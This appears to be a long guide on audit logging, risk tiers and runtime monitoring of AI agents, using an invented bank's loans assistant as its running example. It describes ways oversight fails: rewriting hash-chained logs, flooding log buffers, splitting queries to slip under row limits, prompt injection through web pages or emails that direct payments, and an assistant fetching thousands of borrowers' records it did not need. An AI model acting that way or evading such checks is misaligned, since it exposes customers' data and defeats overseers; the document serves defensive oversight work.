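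Each log entry gets a hash calculated from its own content and the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the text of entry i, h_(i-1) is the previous entry's hash, the two bars mean that the two are joined, and H is the hash function. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0, such as a row of zeros. The log is append-only, meaning software may add entries at the end but may not change or remove earlier ones.

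In the example below, someone changes entry 2 to hide how many borrowers' records the assistant fetched. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters; SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the change | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run 58213 starts for analyst A-2291 | 7c1e | Same | 7c1e |
| 2 | Query returns 4,000 rows with names | b940 | Query returns 40 rows with names | 51aa |
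| 3 | Report saved to credit risk folder | 2fd8 | Same | e06b |

If the culprit changes only the text of entry 2, an auditor who recalculates its hash gets 51aa but finds b940 in the log. Replacing b940 with 51aa moves the mismatch to entry 3, because entry 3's hash depends on entry 2's hash.

But the formula contains no secret, so the culprit can also recalculate everything from entry 2 onwards and make the altered log consistent from start to finish. The auditor can detect this only with a copy of the original latest value, 2fd8, kept somewhere the culprit cannot reach. The same copy lets the auditor detect the deletion of the last few entries, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

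The outside copy is tiny, so the bank could send one every minute to a separate company or to an internal audit department with its own systems. A culprit can still rewrite anything added since the last copy, which during the working day would be about 25,000 tool calls with hourly copies and about 400 with copies every minute.

Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, whose writer is developing a log-signing tool, argues for digitally signing each action with a key that the agent does not hold. This stops the agent from forging entries, but whoever controls the key can still sign a false history. Shah and Kathrotia leave that threat out of their design, which assumes an honest operator and an uncompromised harness. A bank under investigation can't ask a regulator to make the same assumptions, so it needs the outside copy. Chaining also makes it harder to delete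 personal data later, which is a retention problem.

### Events that nobody recorded

A hash chain protects only the entries added to it. If the wrapper failed to log the borrower query, the harness would calculate the hash of the saved report directly from the hash of the opening entry. Every value would be correct and the outside copy would match, so neither would reveal the missing query.

Numbering the entries leaves a visible gap if a record is lost after the harness has numbered it, but it can't reveal an action that never reached the harness. Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that an attacker could steer an agent onto an unlogged channel or flood the harness with events, and they leave both problems open.

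The best check on a log is a second record made by different software. If the database's access log shows 11 queries for run 58213 and the assistant's log shows ten, the assistant's log is missing one. Finding such gaps is a stronger reason to combine internal and boundary capture than the extra detail. The bank could compare the counts automatically every night without reading any borrower's data.

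### What US authorities expect so far

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* in February 2026. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents can log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner", and how to tie an agent's actions to a person's authorisation so that nobody can credibly deny those actions later, a property called non-repudiation.

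These are questions for public comment. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments. The planned result is a practice guide with worked examples, so for now the bank can clearly see what the centre considers important but has no requirements to comply with.

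A hash chain makes tampering evident to someone who checks it, but it cannot make a record tamper-proof. Non-repudiation also depends on people reading what they approve. NIST's blog post warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, and even a perfectly preserved record of such a click proves little about what the person meant to authorise.

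### What gets lost in long runs

An assistant that works for hours changes its working material, and a log of tool calls may not record those changes. Four of these changes matter most to an investigator.

| Change | What can go wrong | What the harness should record |
|---|---|---|
| Shortened context: a summary replaces older messages | The summary omits one of the user's instructions | Which instructions survived, with a link to the full text |
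| Rewritten memory: the assistant merges notes kept from earlier runs | A claim from a web page becomes an established fact | Where each note came from and how far to trust it |
| Rollback: the harness returns to an earlier state after a mistake | Files go back, but the discarded text still affects the model | Which saved files belong with which state of the model's server |
| Delegation: a subagent takes over part of the task | The subagent gets too much access or passes on bad data | The task, data and permissions handed over, and what came back |

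Suppose the analyst had written "use totals only, no names". Loading a large table fills the context, so the application replaces the older messages with a summary that omits the instruction. The assistant then queries names. The log would contain both the instruction and the query, so the assistant would appear to have disobeyed an instruction that was no longer in its context. The bank would need to fix the summariser, since a stricter instruction would not help.

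This failure is common, at least in tests. Shah and Kathrotia cite *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), in which methods for shortening the context kept an average of only 17% of users' constraints. Picking out the constraints in a separate step and pinning them preserved most. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) found that merging notes in memory dropped limits on how far to rely on a source in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

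Rollback is the least obvious of the four. A model's server may keep its processed version of earlier text, called the KV cache, to avoid repeating work. *Aborted but Not Forgotten* (2026) found that cached data left over from an abandoned attempt changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the new request didn't include the discarded text. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case. A bank that runs the model on its own machines can record the cache's identifier. A customer of a model company often can't see the identifier, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest noting that in the log.

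An approval can also remain valid after a rollback. If a person approves one export of data and the assistant restarts after a crash, the assistant may use the same approval again. The harness should count how many times the assistant uses each approval and keep the count where a rollback cannot reset it.

### A test of logging for long runs

Shah and Kathrotia built a system that writes a hash-chained record at eight kinds of transfer, including the four changes above, each tool action and each result the agent reads. They tested it on 240 multi-step runs and deliberately inserted a fault into half of them. The six types of fault, with 20 runs each, included a dropped instruction, a reused approval, an incomplete rollback and a subagent with too much access.

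| Log | Faulty runs detected | Clean runs wrongly flagged | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry-style spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, fixed rules only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry-style log produced many false alarms because it kept no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked suspicious. In the new system, fixed rules, such as comparing identifiers before and after a summary, caught most faults and missed only instructions that had been lost in a paraphrase. The most valuable records showed which content fed into which step. Without them, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

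The overhead was small. Across 20,000 trials, records averaged 524 bytes, and the median delay per transfer ranged from 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, with the longest delay for shortened context. At the bank, one action record and one result record for each of 200,000 daily tool calls would come to about 230 megabytes a day. The storage figure excludes the payload, and the delay figures exclude checks that call a language model.

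The detection rates deserve more caution because the researchers chose the faults, and chose kinds that their records were designed to expose. The ordinary logs lacked the necessary fields, so they were bound to do badly. The 98.3% figure therefore shows that the design catches the faults it targets, but is little guide to what share of real incidents it would catch. Shah and Kathrotia call for broader tests on live systems. There were no false alarms in 120 clean runs, but that is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%, which could mean 250 false alarms a day at 10,000 runs a day.

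Recording these changes is worthwhile whatever the exact rates are, because an investigator can't find a dropped instruction if the log doesn't include the summary.

### When logging fails

Sooner or later the log store will be full, slow or unreachable while analysts are waiting for answers. The assistant can then continue without logging, buffer its records (hold them temporarily and send them later) or stop. The bank should decide in advance which of these the assistant will do, based on the harm an unrecorded action could do and whether anyone could undo it.

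| Action | If logging fails | Why |
|---|---|---|
| List the available tables | Continue, and log the gap later | The action changes nothing and exposes no personal data |
| Query arrears totals | Buffer, and stop if the buffer fills up | The bank will want the record, but a delay does little harm |
| Read 4,000 named borrowers' records | Stop | The bank could not later account for the disclosure |
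| Send a report outside the bank | Stop | Nobody can reliably call the data back |

Buffers are rarely too large to store. At the bank's rate of seven calls a second, an hour of action and result records would need less than 30 megabytes, although full query results would need much more. The greater danger is that the machine holding the buffer crashes and loses it. The buffer should be on disk, where the assistant cannot access it, with each entry numbered and chained so that the records can be added to the main log in order.

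Stopping when a log write fails works only if the harness detects the failure before it acts. For riskier actions, the harness should log what it is about to do, wait for the log store to confirm the entry, run the tool, and then log the result. If the second write fails after a query for borrowers' records, the query has already run, but the harness can still withhold the records from the model. Investigators also know to look at any action logged without a matching result.

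An attacker can exploit either policy. Shah and Kathrotia list overflowing a log buffer among the ways to make an agent's harness skip records. By flooding the log, an attacker could prevent evidence from being recorded if the assistant keeps running, or put the assistant out of service if it stops. For the loans assistant, the bank should accept the outage, because analysts can write their own queries for an afternoon. An assistant that blocks fraudulent payments would need a second log store as a backup, since stopping it could let fraud through.

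## How exposure and sensitivity set the level of monitoring

If a reviewer needed ten minutes to check one run, the bank would need about 220 people to check all 10,000 runs a day. It therefore has to save its closest monitoring for the assistants that could do the most harm. Exposure and sensitivity largely determine which assistants those are. Exposure is who can reach an assistant, who receives its output, what outside content it reads and which systems it can affect. Sensitivity is how much harm would follow if someone disclosed, altered or misused the data it handles.

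### Users, recipients, untrusted input and reachable systems

The four parts of exposure don't always rise together. Only credit risk analysts use the loans assistant, but if the bank emailed the assistant's reports to an outside auditor, they would reach a wider group than its users. Anyone can use a chatbot that tells the public when branches open, yet the chatbot may be unable to affect any other system.

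Untrusted text, which could contain hidden instructions, can come from the web or, less obviously, from a customer's complaint that staff have pasted into the notes column of the borrowers table. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that can read the web with one limited to a knowledge base that trusted internal teams maintain. The loans database falls between the two, because staff maintain it but customers supply some of its text.

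IMDA counts access to external systems as increasing both the likelihood of harm, because hostile content can enter, and its severity, because data can leak. Adding a single web tool to the loans assistant would increase both.

### Data class and the consequence of error

Sensitivity depends on both the class of data and what happens if the assistant gets something wrong. Most banks record the class with labels such as "public" or "confidential: personal data". A bank's mortgage rates are public, for example, but an assistant that misquotes them could lead a family to take on a loan it can't afford.

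IMDA adds that sensitive data poses more risk when an agent has persistent memory. If the loans assistant kept notes between runs, a borrower's income that it read for one analyst could later appear in another analyst's report.

### Autonomy and reversibility

An assistant that chooses its own steps is less predictable than one that follows a fixed procedure, so IMDA treats autonomy as a factor that makes harm more likely. OCBC, a Singapore bank, keeps autonomy low in the agents its private banking arm uses to draft memos on where clients' wealth came from. The agents do narrow tasks such as extracting figures from tax documents, start only when a set workflow triggers them, and leave every decision to a person. These limits make unexpected behavior less likely, but they don't reduce the damage to a client if a tax document leaks.

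Harm is worse when it can't be reversed. IMDA considers reversibility only for agents that can modify data or systems. Its example is that an agent can reschedule a meeting but can't take back an email sent outside the organization. That excludes the loans assistant, which can't change the customer database. But any disclosure it makes is irreversible, so the bank should not assume that harm from a read-only assistant can be undone.

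A simple way to set the monitoring level is to base it on exposure and sensitivity, then raise it by one if the assistant can do something irreversible without a person's approval.

### Stanford's risk levels and deployment categories

*Know Your Risks*, Stanford's guidance on AI agents, classifies every system twice, first by risk level. Each level includes the oversight of the levels below it.

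| Risk level | Main criteria | Oversight added |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Internal information only; low-risk data; read-only; no outside exposure; easily reversible | Checklist before deployment; users who know good practice; continuous reassessment by the owner |
| Moderate | Structured analysis of internal data; informs internal decisions; limited tool use in set workflows | Regular monitoring; accuracy tests; a way to reach a human; data risk assessment for outside or unapproved systems |
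| High | Handles administrative, high-risk or health data; works across core systems without human oversight; actions that are hard to reverse | Human oversight; data risk assessment in every case; data owner kept informed; annual review; tested off switch |

The second classification depends on where the agent acts and who receives its output.

| Category | Credentials and recipients | Main risk | Oversight |
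|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | One person's credentials; output mostly for that person | Data leaving the university | Usage policy and training; approved tools; single sign-on; searches for unapproved tools |
| Internal workflow | A department's or service account, often with high privileges | Privileged actions at scale | Minimum permissions; isolated environments; human review; comprehensive audit logging; periodic re-review |
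| External-facing | Output goes to people outside the university | Reputational, legal and regulatory harm | Disclosure that it is AI; content filters; a named person on call; continuous monitoring |

Comprehensive audit logging therefore comes with the internal workflow category, and continuous monitoring with the external-facing one. This split makes some sense, because an internal agent with high privileges can do damage that nobody notices for weeks, so investigators need a full record, while someone needs to step in quickly when a chatbot insults an applicant. But unlike the risk levels, the categories aren't cumulative, so someone who followed them literally could monitor an admissions chatbot continuously without keeping a comprehensive log to investigate afterwards. Stanford's general advice to keep audit logs of tool calls partly fills that gap.

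The bank's assistant connects to the database through its own account, LA-03, so it would count as an internal workflow agent. If it logged in with each analyst's credentials instead, it would fit the individual category better. It would then no longer require comprehensive audit logging, even though it would still read the same 4,000 borrowers' records.

A more basic problem is that Stanford's risk levels overlap. Stanford introduces the criteria for each level with the words "any of the following", so meeting one criterion is enough. A read-only assistant that handles high-risk data, like the one at the bank, fits all three levels. It fits Low because it serves internal informational purposes, Moderate because it does structured analysis of high-risk internal data, and High because it handles high-risk data. Stanford gives no rule for choosing between them.

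The sensible reading is that a system must meet every criterion to count as Low but only one to count as High, which would make the bank's assistant High. However, its owner could use the same text to justify a Low rating and avoid regular monitoring. A bank that adopts this scheme should replace "any" with "all" in the Low row and state that the highest matching level applies.

### Singapore's list of factors

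Singapore launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, according to its digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). The framework's June version lists ten factors, five that affect how bad the harm would be and five that affect how likely it is. They include the complexity of the task, the complexity of the system and whether an outside company provides or operates the agent. IMDA doesn't say how to combine the factors or how many levels to have.

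Two companies in the framework's case studies set their own monitoring levels. Dayos, which makes business automation software, scored each type of IT support ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Based on these scores, the agent handles about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer, with biweekly audits of a sample. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include changes to security settings.

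MSD, a pharmaceutical company, sorts agents into five levels by how independently they act and by factors such as their permissions and data. It considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels, so before allowing that much autonomy, it is adding gateway software that enforces policy during a run.

Dayos set levels by type of task, so one agent can have several levels. The bank could do the same, since most questions about arrears need only totals and a few need named borrowers.

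IMDA advises giving priority to high-risk activities when logging, such as database record updates and financial transactions. Both examples involve changing something, so a bank that relied on them might pay little attention to a query that only read 4,000 customers' records.

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, has a similar emphasis in its July 2026 paper on SAFR, a framework for AI agents in finance. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR covers what an agent may do, how to assess proposed actions before they run and which records to keep, but it is not regulatory guidance. Fintech News Singapore reports that SAFR is for agents that act on their own, for example by starting payments, and not for those that only make recommendations. The loans assistant would probably fall outside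 SAFR's scope, although it could still leak data.

### The tiers attributed to the IAPP

*Agentic AI Governance Framework* (2026), a blog post by MintMCP, which sells software for controlling agents, credits a three-tier framework to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP). In MintMCP's version, controls increase with an agent's impact, and medium-impact agents get "enhanced monitoring and approval workflows".

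The scheme looks different in the original, *AI governance in the agentic era*, an article that Heather Domin, a vice president at the IT company HCLTech, contributed to the IAPP's website. The IAPP's notice for a 2025 web conference with the same title describes the three tiers as foundational, risk-based and societal guardrails. These are kinds of safeguard, and one assistant could need all three at once, so they can't serve as a scale of monitoring. The scheme also isn't an IAPP standard. The IAPP calls itself "policy neutral" in an editor's note to a preview of the article series, which HCLTech co-sponsored.

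Singapore's framework, from IMDA, organises its guidance into four areas and does not use the three tiers, although MintMCP also presents it as a more detailed version of them. The bank can take from Stanford and IMDA the general idea that controls should grow with risk, but it would have to write the monitoring levels itself.

### Adding scores, taking the highest or using a table

Suppose the bank scores each part of exposure and sensitivity from 1 to 3.

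| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | One trained team | Any employee | Customers or the public |
| Recipients | The user's own team | Other departments | People outside the bank |
| Untrusted input | None expected | Approved websites | Any website, or messages from the public |
| Reachable systems | Reads internal systems | Sends web requests or changes internal records | Makes payments or sends messages outside |
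| Data class | Public data, or totals for large groups | Confidential business data | Customers' personal data |
| Consequence of error | Someone will probably notice and fix it | A poor business decision | Direct harm to a customer |

It wants four levels of monitoring. Level 1 is standard, and Levels 2 to 4 are increasingly strict forms of enhanced monitoring.

The first option is to add the six scores, with 6 to 9 points giving Level 1, 10 to 12 Level 2, 13 to 15 Level 3 and 16 to 18 Level 4. The second is to let the highest score decide, so that a single 3 puts an assistant at Level 4. The third is a two-way table, which takes the highest exposure score and the highest sensitivity score and looks up the pair:

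| | Low exposure (1) | Medium exposure (2) | High exposure (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sensitivity (1) | Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Medium sensitivity (2) | Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| High sensitivity (3) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |

The next table shows the results of all three methods for four versions of the loans assistant and for the chatbot that gives branch opening hours. The scores are in the same order as the parts above.

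| Assistant | Exposure | Sensitivity | Adding | Highest | Two-way table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans assistant, totals only | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 6: Level 1 | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| With customers' records | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3, 2 | 9: Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 2 |
| With web access as well | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 3, 2 | 11: Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 3 |
| Opened to customers | 3, 3, 3, 2 | 3, 3 | 17: Level 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 |
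| Opening-hours chatbot | 3, 3, 3, 1 | 1, 1 | 12: Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 2 |

Adding the scores gives the wrong answer in the second row. The loans assistant can now read every borrower's income and payment history, but its four low exposure scores keep its total at 9, so it stays at the standard level. The opening-hours chatbot, which has no secrets to reveal, gets closer monitoring. Even if the loans assistant scored 3 for both parts of sensitivity, its total would be 10, still below the chatbot's 12.

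Part of the problem is that exposure has four scores and sensitivity has only two. If the bank averaged each group before adding, the loans assistant and the chatbot would both score 3.5, and the total still wouldn't show whether the danger comes from the data or from the people who can reach it.

Taking the highest score never hides a danger, but it puts four of these five assistants at Level 4. Reviewers would have to divide their time among all four, and giving the loans assistant web access would not raise its level because it would already be at the highest one.

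The two-way table works best here, but it has weaknesses. Its nine cells are judgements, and another bank might reasonably put high sensitivity with low exposure at Level 3. It also puts the loans assistant with customers' records and the chatbot together at Level 2. Unlike a total, however, the table shows that the loans assistant is there because of the data it handles and the chatbot because the public uses it. The bank should therefore concentrate on what the loans assistant fetches and who can read its log, and on what the chatbot tells people.

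### What enhanced monitoring adds

No published scheme gives numbers for each level, so the numbers below are a starting point for the invented bank. Reviewers check flagged runs in addition to the randomly selected share.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload capture | Queries, code and reports; column names and row counts of results | Also full results of flagged runs, in a restricted store | Also web pages read and data sent out | Also whole conversations with customers |
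| Live checks | User's permissions | Also whether the query fits the task | Also every outbound request | Also every answer before a customer sees it |
| Random share for human review | 0.1% of runs | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
| Response to a serious alert | Within a week | Next working day | Within an hour | Automatic pause, then a person within 15 minutes |
| Retention | Standard period | Longer for metadata | Longer for flagged payload too | Conversations kept until the time for complaints ends |

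At 10,000 runs a day and ten minutes per review, reviewing 0.5% of runs means checking 50 a day. That takes a little over eight hours, or about one full-time reviewer. Level 4 would need four or five reviewers.

Random review is good at finding common faults. If 1% of runs have a fault that reviewers can recognise, 50 reviews a day have a 92% chance of catching at least one within a five-day week. If only one run a day has the fault, the first catch would take 200 days on average. The bank can't solve this by hiring more reviewers, since even reviewing Level 4's share of runs would take 50 days. Live checks have to catch rare and serious events, though they also make mistakes.

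Response time also matters more as exposure rises. An analyst's faulty report may go unread overnight, and the bank can withdraw it in the morning, but the bank can't undo the disclosure once a customer has read someone else's payment history. IMDA suggests leaving low-priority alerts for a scheduled review and, for more serious ones, halting the agent until a person has reviewed the alert.

### Four versions of the loans assistant

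In the first version, the assistant can access only arrears totals by type of loan. Analysts can compare its figures with the bank's monthly accounts, so they would probably notice an error. Level 1 monitoring is enough, and the queries and code are safe to keep because they contain no personal data.

The second version can read individual borrowers' records, except for the notes column. The users and tools are the same, but the assistant can now fetch 4,000 names to answer a question about totals. If it finds a pattern among individuals, analysts have no monthly accounts to check it against. At Level 2, a live check compares each query with the columns the stated purpose allows.

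The third version can also open pages on a list of approved websites, which exposes it to hidden instructions and gives data a way to leak out. It moves to Level 3, where the harness checks each outbound request. If the bank let the assistant open any website, untrusted input would score 3 and the table would give Level 4. Keeping the list could therefore spare the bank a lot of monitoring.

In the fourth version, customers can ask about their own loans. Anyone with an account can try to get the assistant to reveal another borrower's details, and a wrong answer about a missed payment could cost a customer money. The bank needs Level 4 monitoring and should have it running before the first customer logs in.

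GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, followed that order when it introduced coding assistants in October 2025. It began with its own employees and lower-risk systems, and didn't let the assistants connect to outside tool servers. During that phase it set up central logging and monitoring, which it wanted in place before extending access to other agencies and then to contractors.

### When to change the level

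The bank should reassess an assistant's monitoring level before adding a tool, a data source or a group of users, and before changing the model. The additions change the scores directly. A model change may not affect any score, but the differences between models in the *PrivacyPeek* tests suggest that a new model could still collect far more personal data than the old one.

IMDA's list of triggers is wider, and includes worsening performance, a change in the business and new regulation. It recommends a light review for small changes, such as rewording a prompt, and a full review for a new model or more autonomy. Stanford requires staff to update a classification as capabilities change, but sets an annual review only for high-risk systems. Without a fixed date, a series of small changes can add up to a different assistant that nobody has reassessed. Panellists at a 2026 IAPP summit proposed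 a simple test, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. An organisation picks one live AI system and asks, among other things, which risk tier it is in, when it was last assessed and what would change the result.

An incident should immediately raise the level of monitoring for the assistant involved and for any others that share the suspected fault. The version fields in the log identify those other assistants.

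The monitoring level can also change within a run. In the arrears case, the assistant received the borrowers' records at step 9 and could still open web pages. From then on, a single web request could have sent a borrower's income details outside the bank. The harness can detect this combination with two flags per run, one for personal data in the conversation or the Python workspace and one for an available outbound channel. When both are on, the harness moves the run up a level and holds outbound requests for a check.

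The order of events doesn't matter, because if the assistant reads a web page first, any hidden instructions on the page are already in its context when it fetches the names. The harness could also avoid the problem by withdrawing the web tool as soon as personal data appears. This has little effect on the task if the assistant has already looked up interest rates.

The bank should cover its transfers to the model company by contract and reserve this trigger for other destinations. If those transfers counted as an outbound channel, every run with personal data would set off the trigger. Raising the monitoring level at step 9 doesn't recover the payload from the first eight steps, so the harness has to hold that payload temporarily and delete it at the end of the run if the trigger hasn't fired.

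### Wrong labels and levels that never come down

All of this depends on the bank knowing what its data contains. A table labelled "internal" may have a free-text column where staff have noted a borrower's illness. Summary figures can also be personal data, because the average arrears for a village with one borrower are that borrower's arrears.

If the bank gives the table too low a sensitivity label, the mistake tends to go unnoticed, because the assistant that reads the table gets Level 1 monitoring, which doesn't keep the results that would reveal it. The bank should therefore treat unlabelled data as highly sensitive, refuse to return totals for very small groups, and check the full results from a small sample of Level 1 runs against their labels.

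Monitoring levels also tend to go up and stay up, because managers get blamed if something goes wrong after they lower a level, but not for adding an extra check. As checks accumulate, reviewers fall behind and people approve requests without reading them. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond, because a reviewer who approves everything within seconds provides little oversight.

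The simplest remedy is to give every increase after an incident an end date, so that someone has to argue for keeping it. A permanent reduction should need a reason the bank can verify, such as the removal of a tool or data source. A few months with few incidents is weaker evidence, because the monitoring may have missed some. After its first phase, GovTech reduced the need for approvals by letting users run coding assistants in isolated environments. The assistants could do less damage there, so they were allowed to carry out some commands without asking each time.

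### When the log is more sensitive than the assistant

Enhanced monitoring can expose the sensitive data it is supposed to protect. IMDA warns that such data is more likely to end up in logs by accident when several agents share context, and full capture at the bank would log it deliberately.

The bank can test this objection by scoring the log as if it were another assistant. A log with full query results holds customers' personal data, so its sensitivity is 3. If developers, security staff and an outside monitoring company can all read it, its exposure is also 3, and the table gives Level 4. The log would then be more dangerous than the assistant the bank set out to monitor, which has customers' records but no web access and is only at Level 2.

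The objection is strongest against storing full results, because they hold most of the personal data. Checking a query before it runs, recording column names or having someone on call adds little or no personal data to the log. The bank should strengthen those measures first and keep full results only for flagged runs, in a store that one small team can open. That would bring the log's exposure down to 1 and its level down to 2, the same as the assistant's. If the bank can't restrict access that tightly, it should leave the results out, even though it may then be unable to check a report's arithmetic later.

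## Checking activity while the assistant works

To stop the arrears run from fetching 4,000 borrowers' records, the bank would have had to examine each step early enough to act on it. Even a complete log would not have stopped the run. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a way to detect mistakes and unauthorised actions, and then to trigger automatic safeguards or human review. The institute warns that many of the techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

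The table lists the main kinds of check, from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Check | What it needs from the log | How fast it acts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on one call | Tool, arguments, user, destination | Before the call runs, in milliseconds | Harm that depends on earlier steps |
| Rule over several steps | Also the order and time of steps, approvals, and where each value came from | Before the call runs | Anything the log leaves out; harm in the meaning of a text |
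| Comparison with normal behaviour | Weeks of counts, such as calls, rows and tables | During the run or just after it | Harm that is small or common |
| Language model that reads the trace | Most of the payload | Usually seconds | Steps the assistant should have taken but didn't; errors the two models share |
| Human review | The payload, in readable form | Minutes to days | Most runs, because nobody has time to read them |

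### Fixed rules on tools and destinations

The simplest rules apply to one call at a time. The bank could refuse any web address that isn't on its approved list, or any result that contains names and has more than 500 rows. The second rule would have caught the arrears query. The row count is known only after the query has run, so the harness would have to check the result before passing it to the model.

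Surapani and colleagues argue for deciding whether to allow each tool call when it is made, instead of relying on a broad credential granted at the start. Shah and Kathrotia cite a checking tool, AEGIS, that added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds before each call, or about a sixth of a second over a 20-call run.

Ready-made software may not include such checks. Shah and Kathrotia also cite *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), which examined three frameworks for building agents. All three could limit which tools an agent had, but none checked the arguments of each call by default. With those settings, the bank could remove the assistant's access to the database tool, but it could not allow the tool and block only requests for names.

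An assistant can also easily get around rules on single calls by accident. If it fetched 40 borrowers at a time, it would stay under the 500-row limit and still collect all 4,000 in 100 queries. Surapani and colleagues list aggregation bounds, which limit this kind of accumulation, among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

### Rules over several steps

Whether a call is harmful often depends on what came before it. Temporal logic is a formal language for writing such conditions. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use it to write the rule that an agent may not delete anything without approval:

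□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a))

The square means "at every moment", ∀a means "for every action a", the arrow means "if, then", and the diamond means "at some earlier moment". A monitoring program reads the log in order and reports every step where the condition fails.

The researchers wrote five rules of this form, which required earlier approval for deleting things, switching off protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or devices. They replayed records from three public collections of agent runs, without running any agent themselves, and compared the alerts with each collection's own labels.

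| Collection | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged | Runs with an explicit approval on record | Timestamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, runs by GPT-4o | 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks | 29.3% of 123 | 0 of 6,899 | None |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | Collection has none | 6 of 483 | None |
| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 | 2 of 571 | None |

The false alarms come largely from information missing from the logs. If a log contains no approvals, the second half of the formula can never be true, so every payment and email counts as a violation. The rules in effect flagged any risky action, which a list of keywords could do just as well. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, which often require moving money, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

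AgentDojo's user sends one message at the start of each run, so no one could approve a proposed action during the run. Better record-keeping alone would not have fixed this. For comparison, the researchers examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a test in which the assistant must ask before changing data. In 52.5% of them, the user gave explicit permission before the change. An organisation therefore has to make the assistant ask for permission and then log the user's answer.

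Because the records had no timestamps, the researchers also could not use them to test rules that depend on elapsed time, such as whether a person had consented to an export within the past 24 hours. To show that such a rule works, they had to write their own logs, in which an export 12 hours after consent passed and one 48 hours after consent failed. This test demonstrates that temporal logic can express the rule, but it does not measure how often the rule would catch real harm.

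Suppose the bank required approval for any web request made after a run had read personal data, and let each approval last 15 minutes. The check on a request at 10:50 would depend on what the log held:

| Approval in the log | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| For this address, at 10:44 | Allowed |
| For this address, at 9:30 | Violation, because the approval has expired |
| For this address, with no time | Impossible to decide |
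| None, because the log doesn't record approvals | Violation every time, even if somebody approved |

Rules work better when the log records where a value came from. Kekatos and colleagues describe two banking runs with the same three calls: read the inbox, list past transactions, send money. In the legitimate run, the payee's account number appears among the past transactions, but in the attacked run it appears only in an email that tells the assistant to pay. A rule that flagged only payments to unfamiliar accounts reduced false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless banking runs, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. That comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but a pooled test on 700 from many models also found a clear reduction in false alarms.

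The study also found that monitors have little time to act. In the AgentDojo attacks, a rule triggered an alert before the final harmful call in 52.4% of cases and only at that call in another 17.7%. The early alerts had a median lead of one tool call, so a monitor running even a few steps behind would often be too late. The study did not include stopping a live agent, so it doesn't show what an agent would do after a refusal.

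GPT-4o is an old model, and detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7% across the 22 models in AgentDojo's records, so the rates are a poor guide to a current assistant. The problem of missing fields, however, doesn't depend on the model. The researchers propose 12 fields that would make such rules checkable, including the time, the approval and the trustworthiness of each source. The bank's sample record already has the first two but would need to add the third.

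R-Judge shows a limit of rules about the order of steps. Most of its unsafe runs were harmful because of the content of a text, such as bad advice, which these rules cannot detect.

### Comparison with normal behaviour

The bank can also learn what a typical run looks like and flag unusual ones. It might track, for each team, the number of queries, the rows returned, the tables used and the time of day. This requires only metadata, so it adds little personal data to the log, and it can be done during a run.

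However, unusual runs are often harmless. If the bank flags the most unusual 0.1% of runs, it will get ten alerts a day even when nothing is wrong, and staff will run many large but legitimate queries at the end of a quarter. A new model release may also change the pattern overnight, and the bank would then have to build a new baseline.

Harmful behaviour can also be normal for an assistant. Some models in the *PrivacyPeek* tests collected unnecessary data in about half of their tasks. If the loans assistant had done the same since its first day, fetching names would be part of the baseline and would never stand out. The bank should use this method to find sudden changes, and compare queries with the stated purpose to find long-standing harmful behaviour.

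### Language models that read the trace

A language model can judge things that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether a query makes sense for the analyst's question. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of this monitoring that takes little compute, which Anthropic uses to look for misuse of its Claude models. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the request was potentially harmful, the kind of harm, and whether Claude refused. It also gives a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation.

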